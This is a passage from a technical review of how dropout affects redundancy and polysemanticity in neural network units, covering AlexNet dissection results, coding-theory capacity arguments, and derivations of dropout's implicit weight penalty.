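Zhou and colleagues trained a variant of their Places205 AlexNet without dropout in the fully connected layers. Its accuracy was 49.2 percent, against about 50.0 percent for the baseline, and its conv5 layer had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. As with batch normalization, the evidence is a chart of counts for a single network. The repeated baselines had similar totals, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how the split between textures and objects varied from run to run.

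A unit that detects only stripes is as monosemantic as one that detects only dogs, so a shift from objects to textures does not by itself mean that polysemanticity has risen. However, when people checked the automatic labels for conv5 in the scene-trained AlexNet, they accepted 75 percent of the labels on object units but only 39 percent of those on texture units. Some of the extra texture detectors may therefore be units that respond to a mixture of things and happen to overlap with a texture label.

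Both networks used dropout in their fully connected layers and not in conv5, so it could affect conv5 only through the gradients from the layers above. Suppose one conv5 channel detects beds. Many fc6 neurons can take input from that channel, so when dropout removes some of them, others still pass on the information. This means fc6 can provide the needed redundancy without a second bed detector in conv5. Dropout in the fully connected layers therefore creates no direct pressure to copy or mix features in conv5.

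Zhou and colleagues do not explain why object detectors became scarcer without dropout, but overfitting is a plausible cause. Without dropout, fully connected layers can more easily fit the training images through accidental combinations of textures, which leaves little error to train conv5 to detect objects. Their comparison of training tasks is consistent with this. AlexNets trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as solving image puzzles or restoring color, had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to weaker supervision.

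### Dropout on the measured layer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues added channel dropout to conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places365. It set each channel's whole activation map to zero with a probability of 50 percent. Dropping scattered positions would have removed much less, because neighboring positions in a map carry similar information. This network and its baseline both kept the usual dropout in fc6 and fc7. Accuracy was 2 percent lower with the added dropout.

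Zhou, Sun and colleagues then removed conv5 units one at a time and recorded the damage to the worst-affected class, as in their test of batch normalization. For every unit, the damage was much smaller than in the baseline. They concluded that dropout had spread class-specific information across all the units. Using Network Dissection, they also found far fewer interpretable units in conv5. But removing a single unit from conv4, which had no dropout, did more damage to its worst-affected class than in the baseline. They describe this as compensation.

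Zhou, Sun and colleagues write that dropout greatly reduces the number of interpretable units, and they describe their chart as a histogram of such units. Taken literally, this is a count of all units that pass the cutoff, whereas Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts. Copying alone can lower the number of distinct concepts, but it would not lower the number of units that pass, because a second bed detector passes just as the first one does. On the literal reading, the drop would therefore mean that many units had become mixtures or had come to respond to things without a label in Broden. The wording is the only evidence for this reading, because they give no numbers and do not report distinct concepts separately. The ablation result does not distinguish copies from mixtures, because both make single units less important.

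The difference in accuracy also complicates the comparison. On average, only 128 of the 256 channels in conv5 were available at any training step, so the network with dropout may have learned less. Object and part detectors take time to form, and Zhou and colleagues first saw them in the Places205 AlexNet after about 10,000 training iterations. A fairer comparison would have given the network with dropout a wider conv5 or longer training, until the two accuracies matched. Lower accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole drop in detectors, though, since the AlexNet with batch normalization lost many of its detectors without losing accuracy.

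### Why the two results are compatible

Together, the two experiments cover three arrangements of dropout.

| Layers with dropout | Accuracy | Effect on units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 percent on Places205 | Fewer object detectors and more texture detectors in conv5 than with the usual arrangement |
| fc6 and fc7 (usual) | About 50.0 percent on Places205 | Baseline |
| conv5, fc6 and fc7 | 2 percent below the baseline on Places365 | Far fewer interpretable units in conv5; single units in conv4 matter more to particular classes |

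The results are compatible if dropout affects different layers differently. Dropping a layer's neurons during training favors spreading information across the layer, because any one neuron may be missing. This does not apply to the layer below, since its neurons are always present and each connects to many neurons above. In the first experiment, conv5 was just below the dropout, and more of its units were object detectors when dropout was on. In the second, conv4 was just below the dropout, and its units became more important to particular classes.

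This parallel is suggestive, but the conv5 result comes from concept labels and the conv4 result from damage to classes. A conv4 unit could also become more important without any change in what it detects, if more conv5 channels came to depend on it. Both experiments used AlexNet on scene photographs, with a single dropout setting in each, so they do not show the dropout rate at which units in a dropped layer start to lose their labels.

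### Just enough copies

Morcos and colleagues proposed that a network could withstand dropout without becoming robust in general. With enough spare capacity, it could copy the information in one direction of activation space to several others, and would then lose that information only if all the copies were missing at once. Training would favor only as many copies as are needed to protect against the dropout rate in use.

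A few copies of a piece of information can be enough to make its loss to dropout unlikely. If k neurons hold the same information and dropout removes each with probability p, it removes all of them with probability pᵏ. Keeping this probability at or below 1 percent requires two copies at a dropout rate of 0.1, three at 0.2, four at 0.3 and seven at 0.5. Suppose the network classifies an image correctly only if ten separate pieces of information survive, each stored twice. All ten survive about 90 percent of the time when 10 percent of the neurons are removed, but only about 6 percent of the time when half are removed. A network trained at a low dropout rate could therefore tolerate that rate but fail at rates not far above it.

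To test the idea, Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels, while others learned randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. They trained these networks for 5,000 passes through the data, compared with 640 for their MNIST networks without dropout. They then repeated the removal test they had used for batch normalization, measuring accuracy on the training images because no network can predict random labels for new images.

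Both kinds of network lost little accuracy until the fraction of neurons removed reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks that had memorized random labels soon began to decline, and they got worse much faster than the others. The copying argument predicts this pattern.

The networks trained on true labels fit the argument less well. A higher dropout rate should have produced more copies and therefore more robustness, but these networks were about equally robust whichever rate was used. Their robustness may come more from the task, since many parts of an image help identify a digit. The memorizing networks were more fragile, but Morcos and colleagues found the same difference in networks trained without dropout. The main evidence for copying is the point at which the memorizing networks began to fail.

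### What copies would do to neurons

A layer can hold several copies of each feature and still have only monosemantic neurons, if it has enough neurons. For example, a layer of 12 neurons can represent six features with two copies of each, one copy per neuron. Three copies of each would take 18 neurons. The layer could then keep only four features, each in three monosemantic neurons, or keep all six and make some neurons polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues favor the loss of features as an explanation of their results, in which dropout reduced the number of effective features, most sharply in narrow networks.

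At the dropout rate that Zhou, Sun and colleagues used, this pressure could be severe. Seven monosemantic copies of every feature would leave room for only 36 features in the 256 channels of conv5. A network that must distinguish 365 kinds of scene would probably do better by mixing features than by keeping so few. A network need not keep seven copies of every feature, so the figure is only an illustration of how a need for redundancy could produce mixed units in a layer with too few channels for its features.

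Morcos and colleagues did not look for copies directly, and they report class selectivity for networks with and without batch normalization but not for networks with and without dropout. Their experiment therefore shows how much damage a network can take but doesn't establish whether its neurons are polysemantic. Selectivity scores would not have revealed the copies either. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) point out in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that two neurons with identical outputs both score highly on mutual information with the class, even though the network could do without either one.

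### Is there more redundancy with dropout?

Direct measurements of redundancy give mixed support to the copying argument. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) reports that dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers of networks trained on two logic-gate tasks, which are far simpler than image classification. *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (2024) compares ten pairs of classifiers that differed only in whether they used dropout at a rate of 0.5. Total correlation, which measures how much information the neurons of a layer share, was slightly lower with dropout in the first hidden layer. The paper's explanation is that the first layer extracts basic, sparse features that gain little from being spread out.

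Amjad and colleagues also found differences between layers. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10 with several kinds of regularization, and averaged results over 35 to 50 networks per setting. In the MNIST networks with dropout, most neurons in the first hidden layer carried less information about the class than any neuron in the second. Removing the least informative neurons from the whole network therefore removed almost only first-layer neurons, and accuracy collapsed. Within a single layer, more informative neurons were generally more important.

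This is a reason to be cautious about the experiment by Morcos and colleagues, who removed neurons from all layers of their MNIST networks together. A single curve for the whole network cannot show which layers contain the redundant neurons. Amjad and colleagues also saw signs of redundancy without dropout. In FashionMNIST networks trained with weight decay, they could remove the 50 lowest-ranked of the 100 neurons in the second hidden layer with a negligible effect on accuracy. Each of these neurons carried a good deal of information about the class, so they were not inactive or irrelevant. A network's tolerance to losing neurons is therefore weak evidence that dropout has changed its code, unless it is compared with a similar network trained without dropout.

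### Dropout in VGG and ResNet

The VGG-13 comparison in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* is part of a larger test of dropout on newer architectures. The larger test covers four networks trained on the 26-class subset of ImageNet, with and without 40 percent dropout. The scores are again clarity, polysemanticity and redundancy for neurons in the penultimate layer. The table gives the change in each score with dropout, in percentage points.

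| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | +5.3 | +0.4 | +3.5 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalization | +4.1 | −6.3 | +2.5 |
| ResNet-34 | −1.0 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.7 |

Dropout made the neurons of both VGG networks clearer, the opposite of its effect on conv5 in AlexNet. Only the VGG network with batch normalization also became less polysemantic. One neuron in the plain VGG-13 responded to both feathers and sunsets, while its closest match in the network with dropout responded only to flamingo feathers. The ResNets hardly changed. ResNet-50's clarity ranged from 44.3 to 47.7 percent across repeats of the default training, so a difference of less than a point means little. The gains in the VGG networks are much larger than the variation between their repeats.

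The higher redundancy in the VGG networks agrees with the copying argument, but neurons specializing in the same class could also explain it. The researchers judged that neurons became more specific to single classes under dropout. The layer has 512 neurons for only 26 classes, or about 20 per class, and neurons that specialize in the same class will tend to have similar top images whether or not they are copies. The score measures whether two neurons respond to images that look alike, not whether the network uses them for the same purpose. It would count zebra stripes and fish stripes as similar even if the classifier needed them to tell the two animals apart.

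The ratio of neurons to classes may also help explain why dropout affected VGG-13 and AlexNet so differently. The VGG layer has more than enough neurons for each class to have several monosemantic ones. Conv5 in AlexNet has 256 channels for 365 classes, so extra copies would soon compete with other features for channels. The placement of dropout may also explain the difference. The description of the VGG experiment gives the dropout rate but not the layers where dropout was applied. If dropout acted only above the measured layer, the gain in clarity would resemble the gain in object detectors in the first AlexNet experiment. The two studies also used different measures. An experiment that applied dropout to the measured layer and varied the dropout rate and layer width separately could distinguish between these explanations.

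## Dropout as noise that rewards redundant codes

The AlexNet and MNIST experiments suggest that dropout makes a layer spread its information over more neurons, but they do not show whether the layer keeps extra copies of each feature or mixes several features in every neuron. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue for mixing. They treat dropout as noise on a communication channel and ask which codes survive it. Their theory gives good reason to expect redundant codes under dropout, but redundancy leads to polysemantic neurons only under further conditions, and their experiments do not test whether it does.

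### A layer as a noisy channel

In information theory, a channel is anything that carries a message, and its capacity is the most information it can carry reliably. Marshall and Kirchner treat each layer as a channel between the layers below and above it. If a layer has m neurons and each can carry H bits, its capacity without noise is C = mH. For 100 neurons of 16 bits each, that is 1,600 bits.

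The most efficient code fills this capacity completely. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, each feature is zero with probability S, so it carries little information on average and several features can share a neuron. Marshall and Kirchner calculate that an optimal code needs

R = 1 − S + [−S log S − (1 − S) log(1 − S)] / H

neurons per feature. The term 1 − S is the share of the time that a feature has a value to transmit, and the bracket is the cost of indicating whether it is present. At S = 0.9 and H = 16, R is 0.13, so one neuron could serve nearly eight features. They report that the formula fits the dimensions per feature that the toy model learned, except at sparsities where the model settled on a sturdier but less compact code. A code this dense reuses each neuron for many features and has nothing in reserve if a neuron fails.

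Dropout causes a kind of noise called erasure, in which a neuron's value arrives either intact or not at all. Let D be the dropout rate. To make a dropped neuron recognizable, Marshall and Kirchner let the code use every value except zero, so that a zero always means dropout. This costs almost nothing, since a 16-bit neuron has 65,536 possible values and gives up only one. With probability 1 − D the neuron survives and the next layer learns all H bits. Otherwise it learns nothing. The average is (1 − D)H per neuron, which is also the most that any code can achieve over an erasure channel. Adding up the m neurons gives

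C_dropout ≈ C(1 − D)

for one layer. What happens over N layers depends on whether the network repairs the damage along the way. Suppose first that every neuron holds different information and that each layer simply passes on what it receives. Dropout removes a fraction D at the first layer, then a fraction D of the remainder at the second, and so on. A piece of information reaches the end only if it survives every layer, so the capacity falls to

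C_N ≈ C(1 − D)^N

If each layer instead carries somewhat less than C, encoded redundantly, the next layer can reconstruct all of it from the neurons that survive dropout and encode it again. Losses no longer accumulate, and the capacity stays near C(1 − D) however many layers there are.

With D = 0.2 and N = 5, the two formulas give 0.8⁵ = 0.33 and 0.8. If each layer has 100 neurons, about 33 of 100 separate values get through five layers without error correction, while a network with error correction could deliver close to 80. At D = 0.5, the numbers are 3 and 50.

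### What error correction requires

Marshall and Kirchner prove the capacity formula for a single layer. Extending it to N layers depends on each layer repairing the damage before passing the information on. Communication engineers had already studied this problem in chains of nodes whose links lose packets. Pakzad, Fragouli and Shokrollahi, in *Coding Schemes for Line Networks*, explain that such a chain can reach the capacity of its weakest link if the nodes decode and re-encode what they receive, but generally falls short if they only forward it. Lun, Médard and colleagues, in *On Coding for Reliable Communication over Packet Networks*, show that nodes can avoid decoding by sending random linear combinations of the packets they have received so far.

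This is encouraging for the theory, because a neural network layer already computes linear combinations of the surviving neurons. But in the scheme of Lun and colleagues, each packet has a header that lists how it combines the original packets, and the receiver needs this list to undo the mixing. A neural network has no such header. It uses the same weights whichever neurons are dropped, and the dropped set changes at every training step, so a later layer doesn't receive an exact record of how earlier losses altered the mixture. The network would have to learn a code that works without this record.

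Width also matters, because codes approach capacity only as they get longer, and a layer's code is as long as its number of neurons. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons stores 70 values so that any 70 surviving neurons are enough to recover them all. At a dropout rate of 0.2, fewer than 70 neurons survive only about 0.6 percent of the time, so all the values get through five such layers 97 percent of the time. A layer of ten neurons that stores seven values in the same way fails 12 percent of the time, and all the values get through five such layers only 53 percent of the time.

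More generally, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Capacity Scalability of Line Networks with Batched Codes* that the achievable rate falls exponentially with the number of links if the code's length is fixed, but can stay constant if the length grows with the logarithm of that number. C(1 − D) is therefore a reasonable approximation for wide layers but a poor one for narrow layers.

Marshall and Kirchner also tested whether a network can learn some error correction. They trained a very deep network to preserve information about its input under dropout, and used a second network to estimate the mutual information between the input and each layer. After training, the information no longer decayed exponentially with depth. They say this shows that error correction is possible in some settings, but it doesn't establish how much of it ordinary networks learn.

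### From redundant codes to polysemantic neurons

Marshall and Kirchner conclude that moderate noise should lead a network to distribute its representation of an input across neurons, and that this discourages a monosemantic code. They illustrate this with three codes. In the monosemantic code, each feature has a single neuron, so the feature is lost if dropout removes that neuron. The superposition code represents as many features as possible, and dropout corrupts it as well. In the polysemantic code, each feature activates several neurons that it shares with other features, and the neurons that remain after dropout are enough to identify it.

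This comparison omits a fourth code, the copying that Morcos and colleagues proposed, in which several monosemantic neurons represent each feature. This code also withstands dropout, so the capacity argument counts against representing each feature with only one neuron, but it is compatible with monosemantic neurons.

Under this theory, dropout could make single neurons less informative while making the layer as a whole easier to decode. Marshall and Kirchner suspect that the densest codes are the hardest to interpret, and redundancy makes a code less dense. In their extreme example, a network receives a prime p, a base g and an exponent x, and computes the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. If its final layer keeps only the result, recovering x from that layer means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe is intractable for suitable primes.

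### Eigenvalue spectra and random projections

Marshall and Kirchner looked for redundancy in trained networks using an autoencoder built on ResNet-18 and initialized with weights from training on ImageNet. The autoencoder compresses each CIFAR-10 image to 256 numbers and rebuilds it. They trained versions with different dropout rates, including 0, 40 and 80 percent, and recorded the activations of each layer.

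They then calculated the eigenvalues of each layer's covariance matrix, which are the variances of the activations along the layer's principal directions. Ordered from largest to smallest, the eigenvalues fall quickly if the activations stay close to a few directions, and are equal if the layer uses all directions equally. In most layers, the k-th eigenvalue was roughly proportional to k^α, with α negative. Without dropout, α was just below −1 in the early layers, rose above −1 in the middle of the network and was −1 or lower in the final layers. Higher dropout rates generally lowered α, so the eigenvalues fell faster.

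In the middle and late layers, especially at the higher dropout rate, the power law fitted less well and the spectrum looked more like a step, with a run of large eigenvalues before a steep drop. A linear error-correcting code would produce a step, because spreading k independent values over m neurons gives k positive eigenvalues and m − k zeros. The trained networks' eigenvalues dropped more gradually than this, and Marshall and Kirchner suggest that the learned code is partly nonlinear.

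They also relate α to capacity:

C_α ≈ C − |α| m log(m/e)

For a layer of 1,024 neurons with α = −1, the loss comes to 8.6 bits per neuron. This appears to be twice the correct value, because the derivation uses the variance, while the number of values that can be told apart along a direction depends on the standard deviation. Correcting this reduces the loss to 4.3 bits, but a faster-falling spectrum still means a lower capacity. The estimates of α rest on less of the spectrum than the formula suggests, because Marshall and Kirchner fitted them only to the 10th through 50th eigenvalues.

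In a second test, they showed the networks a moving dot and projected each layer's activations onto three random directions, so that the frames traced a curve. The curves were smoother in networks trained with more dropout. Random projections also explained more of the variance in the input at higher dropout rates and in deeper layers. They interpret this as a more robust and roughly linear encoding of global properties of the image.

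### Three codes with the same spectrum

None of these measurements can distinguish copies from mixtures. For example, four neurons can store two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each with variance 1.

| Code | Activations of the four neurons | Eigenvalues | Polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron each, two silent | 1.41f₁, 1.41f₂, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | none |
| Two copies each | f₁, f₁, f₂, f₂ | 2, 2, 0, 0 | none |
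| Four mixtures | 0.92f₁ + 0.38f₂, 0.38f₁ + 0.92f₂, −0.38f₁ + 0.92f₂, −0.92f₁ + 0.38f₂ | 2, 2, 0, 0 | all four |

Each code is a rotation of the other two. A rotation Q changes the covariance matrix from Σ to QΣQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues can't distinguish the codes. Random projections can't either, because random directions are still random after a rotation. On average, the three codes give equally smooth curves. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) makes the general point that comparing the axes of two representations requires a measure that is sensitive to rotation.

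The first code in the table has no redundancy, since losing either active neuron loses a feature, yet its spectrum has the same step as the others. A steeper spectrum under dropout could therefore mean that the network has stopped using some directions rather than added redundancy. This is a serious possibility, because Bereska and colleagues found fewer effective features under dropout. The better performance of random projections does not exclude it, because a layer that keeps only a few global properties of the image might also produce that result. The case for redundancy rests more on the capacity argument than on the spectra. With dropout at rate p, the first code keeps each feature with probability only 1 − p, and both of the other codes can do better.

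### When mixtures beat copies

The same four neurons can illustrate when mixing protects features better than copying. Suppose that the decoder knows which neurons dropout has removed, and that only exact recovery of a feature counts. With two copies of each feature, a feature is lost only if both of its neurons are, so the expected number of features recovered is

2(1 − p²)

With the four mixtures, any two surviving neurons give two independent equations in f₁ and f₂, and solving them recovers both features. A single survivor gives one equation with two unknowns, which recovers neither. All four neurons drop out with probability p⁴, and exactly three do so with probability 4p³(1 − p), so the expected number recovered is

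2(1 − 4p³ + 3p⁴)

At p = 0.2, copies recover 1.92 features on average and mixtures recover 1.95. At p = 0.5, copies recover more, 1.50 against 1.38. The two formulas are equal when 1 − 4p + 3p² = 0, which factors as (1 − p)(1 − 3p) = 0, so mixtures are better below p = 1/3 and copies are better above it.

The difference comes from two situations. If exactly two neurons survive, two mixtures always recover both features, but two copies may be of the same feature. If only one survives, a copy still recovers one feature, while a mixture recovers neither. The second situation becomes relatively more common as the dropout rate rises.

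Designers of file storage face the same choice. They can put a whole copy of a file on each of two computers, or they can split the file into two blocks, compute two more from these, and store each block on a different computer so that any two blocks can restore the file. Gaidioz, Koblitz and Santos (2018), in *Exploring High Performance Distributed File Storage Using LDPC Codes*, give a general formula for the probability that a file stored in blocks can be restored. For this four-block example, it reduces to 1 − 4p³ + 3p⁴, where p is the probability that a computer is unavailable. For the practical codes they studied, coded blocks gave much better availability than copies when computers were available 95 or 99 percent of the time. Copies did better at 50 percent, at least when there was little extra storage.

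The advantage of copies at high dropout rates depends heavily on the scoring rule. The table compares the two codes under four rules. The last two give credit for partial recovery by measuring how much of the features' total variance, which is 2, a linear decoder can explain.

| Score | Copies, p = 0.2 | Mixtures, p = 0.2 | Copies, p = 0.5 | Mixtures, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected features recovered exactly | 1.92 | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.38 |
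| Probability of recovering both features | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Variance explained, decoder knows which neurons dropped out | 1.92 | 1.97 | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| Variance explained, same decoder whichever neurons drop out | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If a task needs both features, mixtures are better at every dropout rate between 0 and 1. They are also always better when partial recovery counts and the decoder adapts to the surviving neurons, because a single mixture still gives some information about each feature. With one fixed linear decoder, the two codes perform equally well. Every neuron has the same variance in both codes, so dropout adds the same amount of noise in every direction, and rotating the code makes no difference.

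A trained network probably lies between the last two rows. Its weights stay the same whichever neurons are dropped, but its nonlinear layers may detect some of the dropped neurons, for instance when a normally active neuron outputs zero. Noise from other sources would reduce the advantage of mixtures. If the two surviving neurons have directions 45 degrees apart, solving for the features doubles the noise variance compared with reading each feature from its own neuron.

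In larger codes, mixtures outperform copies up to a higher dropout rate. Suppose ten features are mixed across twenty neurons so that any ten surviving neurons recover all the features. At p = 0.4, this mixed code recovers 8.7 features on average, while keeping two copies of each feature recovers 8.4. At p = 0.5, copies again recover more, 7.5 against 5.9. If the code grows while keeping two neurons per feature, the crossover approaches p = 0.5, because above that rate there are usually fewer surviving neurons than features.

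Mixing therefore helps most when neurons are scarce. At a dropout rate of 0.2, a layer of 100 neurons can store 33 features with three copies of each. The same layer could store 70 features as mixtures, with less than a 1 percent risk of losing any of them. A layer that needs to store 30 features can withstand dropout with only monosemantic neurons, but one that needs to store 60 has to mix features or lose them more often.

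### Redundancy without dropout

Wide layers may be redundant whether or not training uses dropout. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) measured how many randomly chosen neurons they could discard from a layer before a newly trained linear classifier lost 10 percent of its full-layer accuracy. In the penultimate layer of a standard ResNet-50, which has 2,048 neurons, they could discard 90 percent for CIFAR-10 but only 20 percent for the harder task of classifying 102 kinds of flowers.

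They then trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 in that layer. Dropout had almost no effect on redundancy, though they had expected an increase. The layer's width mattered far more. When the layer had only eight neurons, the classifier needed about 90 percent of them to come close to its full accuracy.

This result conflicts less with the capacity argument than it may seem to. A layer with many more neurons than it needs may already be redundant enough to withstand dropout. Nanda and colleagues also trained a new classifier for each set of remaining neurons, so their measure counts information that the original network might not have been able to use without the others. Marshall and Kirchner studied an autoencoder, which has to preserve much more about an image than its class, and applied dropout throughout the network. Even so, dropout added practically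 no redundancy to a wide classifier in the ResNet-50 experiment, which tested for this directly.

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues found strong redundancy in networks trained without dropout. In wide networks, random groups of neurons from the last hidden layer could reconstruct almost the whole layer, with errors that resembled independent noise. About 100 of 512 neurons were enough on CIFAR-10, and about 200 of 1,024 on CIFAR-100. This redundancy appeared only when training included weight decay and continued until the network made no errors on the training images. A ResNet-50 with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, which still misclassified about 8 percent of its ImageNet training images, did not show it. The researchers describe the extra neurons as copying features already present, but they tested groups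 of neurons and did not examine what single neurons respond to, so neurons that each respond to a mixture of features could pass the same test.

Later papers have nonetheless treated the link between dropout and polysemanticity as established. Bereska and colleagues credit Marshall and Kirchner with showing that dropout induces polysemanticity. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) uses the claim that polysemantic codes favor redundancy to motivate a method for detecting questions outside a medical language model's specialty. The method switches off a layer's most active neurons a few at a time until the model's answer changes in meaning. The hypothesis is that more neurons can be switched off before the answer changes if the question is familiar. With three layers combined, the method separated familiar from unfamiliar questions with scores between 0.83 and 0.96, where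 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how many features each neuron carries or compare models trained with different dropout rates, so the method's success is not evidence that dropout makes neurons polysemantic.

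## When dropout lines features up with neurons

The capacity argument explains why a layer trained with dropout should store its features redundantly, but not whether it should give them separate neurons. Two small experiments found that high dropout rates can align features with neurons. In a toy model, this happened once dropout removed more than about half of the neurons at each step. In small classifiers, a dropout rate of 90 percent produced four times as many single-class neurons as training without dropout. Low rates had the opposite effect in both experiments. In a layer with a linear decoder, dropout doesn't favor the neuron axes at any rate, so something else must cause the alignment.

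### The penalty for a linear decoder

Take the toy model without the ReLU at its output, and apply dropout to its hidden layer:

h = Wx

x′ = Wᵀh̃ + b

Here h̃ is the hidden layer after dropout, with the surviving neurons scaled by 1/(1 − p). Row j of W, written rⱼ, holds the weights between neuron j and every feature, so the output is b plus the sum of h̃ⱼrⱼ over all neurons.

The rescaling keeps the average of h̃ⱼ at hⱼ but gives it a variance of hⱼ²p/(1 − p). Dropout removes each neuron independently, so these variances add up. The expected squared error is therefore the error without dropout plus

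p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ hⱼ²‖rⱼ‖²

This second term penalizes the weights. Its coefficient, p/(1 − p), rises with the dropout rate p, from 0.11 at p = 0.1 to 1 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.9.

Now add up the penalty over inputs that each contain one feature at strength 1. For feature i, hⱼ is simply the entry of W in row j and column i, so the values of hⱼ² add up to ‖rⱼ‖² and the total is

p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ ‖rⱼ‖⁴

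Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the error without dropout or the sum of the squared row norms. It can change how that sum is divided among the neurons, and the sum of the fourth powers of the norms is smallest when every row has the same norm. For example, if the squared norms of two rows add up to 2, the sum of the fourth powers is 2 when the norms are equal and 4 when one of them is zero.

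Rotating two perpendicular features of equal strength, each with length 1, doesn't change the sum of the fourth powers of the row norms, because both rows have norm 1 at every angle. Rotation can lower the sum when the features differ in strength. If their directions have squared lengths 1 and 0.5, the sum is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 when they lie on the axes. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives both rows a squared norm of 0.75 and lowers the sum to 1.125. At an angle θ from the axes, the sum is 1.125 + 0.125 cos²(2θ), which is highest on the axes and lowest midway between them. With a linear decoder, then, dropout either has no effect on alignment with the axes or pushes features away from them.

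Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) derived this penalty in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* for linear networks with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs. For an autoencoder that uses the same weights to encode and decode, they proved that all rows have equal norms at every local minimum of the loss, however low the dropout rate. When the two sets of weights are separate, the product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight norms is the same for all neurons at every global minimum. In networks they trained with 80 inputs and 120 outputs, the variance of these products across neurons fell steadily during training, and it fell faster at higher dropout rates.

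The penalty also weakens features. According to their formula for the best autoencoder, dropout subtracts the same amount from every feature's strength and removes any feature that would fall to zero or below. Suppose two neurons store features of strength 1 and 0.5. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the strengths become 0.625 and 0.125. At a rate of two thirds, the second feature disappears, and the first spreads equally over both neurons because the neurons' norms must still be equal. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the analysis to deep linear networks and leaves nonlinear activations as an open question.

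Row norms can be equal whether neurons copy features or mix them. Of the three four-neuron codes compared earlier, the one with two silent neurons has squared row norms of 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the fourth powers of its norms sum to 8. The sum is 4 for both the code with two copies of each feature and the code with four mixtures. The penalty therefore favors redundancy, but it doesn't favor copies over mixtures or the reverse.

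This penalty depends on the neuron axes only because dropout deletes neurons. *Data Dropout in Arbitrary Basis for Deep Network Regularization* (2017) proposes deleting components along any chosen set of axes instead. The same derivation gives a penalty on the weights along those axes. The paper's simulations use a new random set of axes after every pass through the data, so the penalty should not favor any fixed set.

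### Nonlinear neurons that become copies

A nonlinearity in the hidden layer doesn't change the form of the penalty, as long as a linear readout follows the dropped neurons. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, proved this for networks with one output and a squared-error loss. To test whether the penalty accounts for dropout's effect in practice, they trained one set of networks with dropout and another with the penalty added to the loss instead, using the first 1,000 MNIST images. At a small learning rate, both sets reached a test accuracy above 88 percent, compared with 79 percent for a network with neither, and the penalty had almost the same value in both.

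The penalty can turn different neurons into copies of each other. Suppose two neurons together contribute a fixed amount s to the output for some input. The penalty is proportional to s² if one neuron contributes all of it, and half as large if each contributes half. The split can be equal on every input only if the two neurons' activations rise and fall together, which ReLU neurons' activations do if their input weights point in the same direction.

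Zhang and Xu found this clustering, which they call condensation, in ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons. They used initial weights at which gradient descent without dropout leaves each neuron close to its random starting direction. With dropout, the neurons' input weights gathered around a few shared directions. Small initial weights can also produce condensation, according to *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025).

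Copies of this kind conflict with the usual description of dropout as a way to make neurons more independent, which *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) repeats. Both can be true if "independent" means that the network can do without any particular neuron, rather than that neurons respond to different things. Condensation does not by itself make neurons monosemantic. Ten neurons with the same input weights are all polysemantic if the direction they share mixes several features.

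### How an output ReLU can favor the axes

The penalty formula no longer holds when a nonlinearity comes after the dropped neurons. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2016) gives a small example in which dropout reduces the expected error. The network has two inputs and two hidden ReLU neurons, with every weight equal to 1, and the target for the input (1, −1) is 8. Without dropout, the inputs cancel, so the output is 0 and the squared error is 64. With a dropout rate of 0.5 on inputs and hidden neurons, dropout sometimes removes the second input but keeps the first, and the output can then be 4 or 8. The expected squared error falls to 54, a penalty of −10. The paper also shows that, in networks with hidden ReLUs, the penalty often rises over one range of dropout rates and falls over another.

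In the toy model, the relevant nonlinearity is the ReLU at the output. In one example, two neurons store four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and each input contains one feature at strength 1. If the pairs lie on the axes, each feature uses a single neuron, so dropout either keeps that neuron or leaves every neuron at zero. If the pairs are rotated by 45 degrees, each feature uses both neurons. Dropping one of them then halves the reading of the correct feature and gives an absent feature the same half-strength reading.

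With no output bias, both codes have an expected squared error of p when their directions have the best length. A positive bias makes their errors differ because it supplies a default guess when dropout leaves the whole layer at zero, which happens with probability p for the code on the axes but only p² after the rotation. The table gives the expected error when each code has its best length and bias.

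| Dropout rate | Pairs on the axes | Pairs rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.462 |
| 0.8 | 0.622 | 0.647 |

The linear case has no such effect because the expected error of a linear decoder depends only on the mean and variance of the noise. With a ReLU, it depends on the whole distribution, including how often the layer outputs all zeros. The advantage of the axes shrinks if the data include many blank inputs, because any positive bias causes an error on them. With one blank input for every single-feature input, the figures at a rate of 0.5 become 0.464 and 0.489. The example compares two orientations of one code, so it shows only that an output ReLU can favor the axes.

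### Experiments with the toy model

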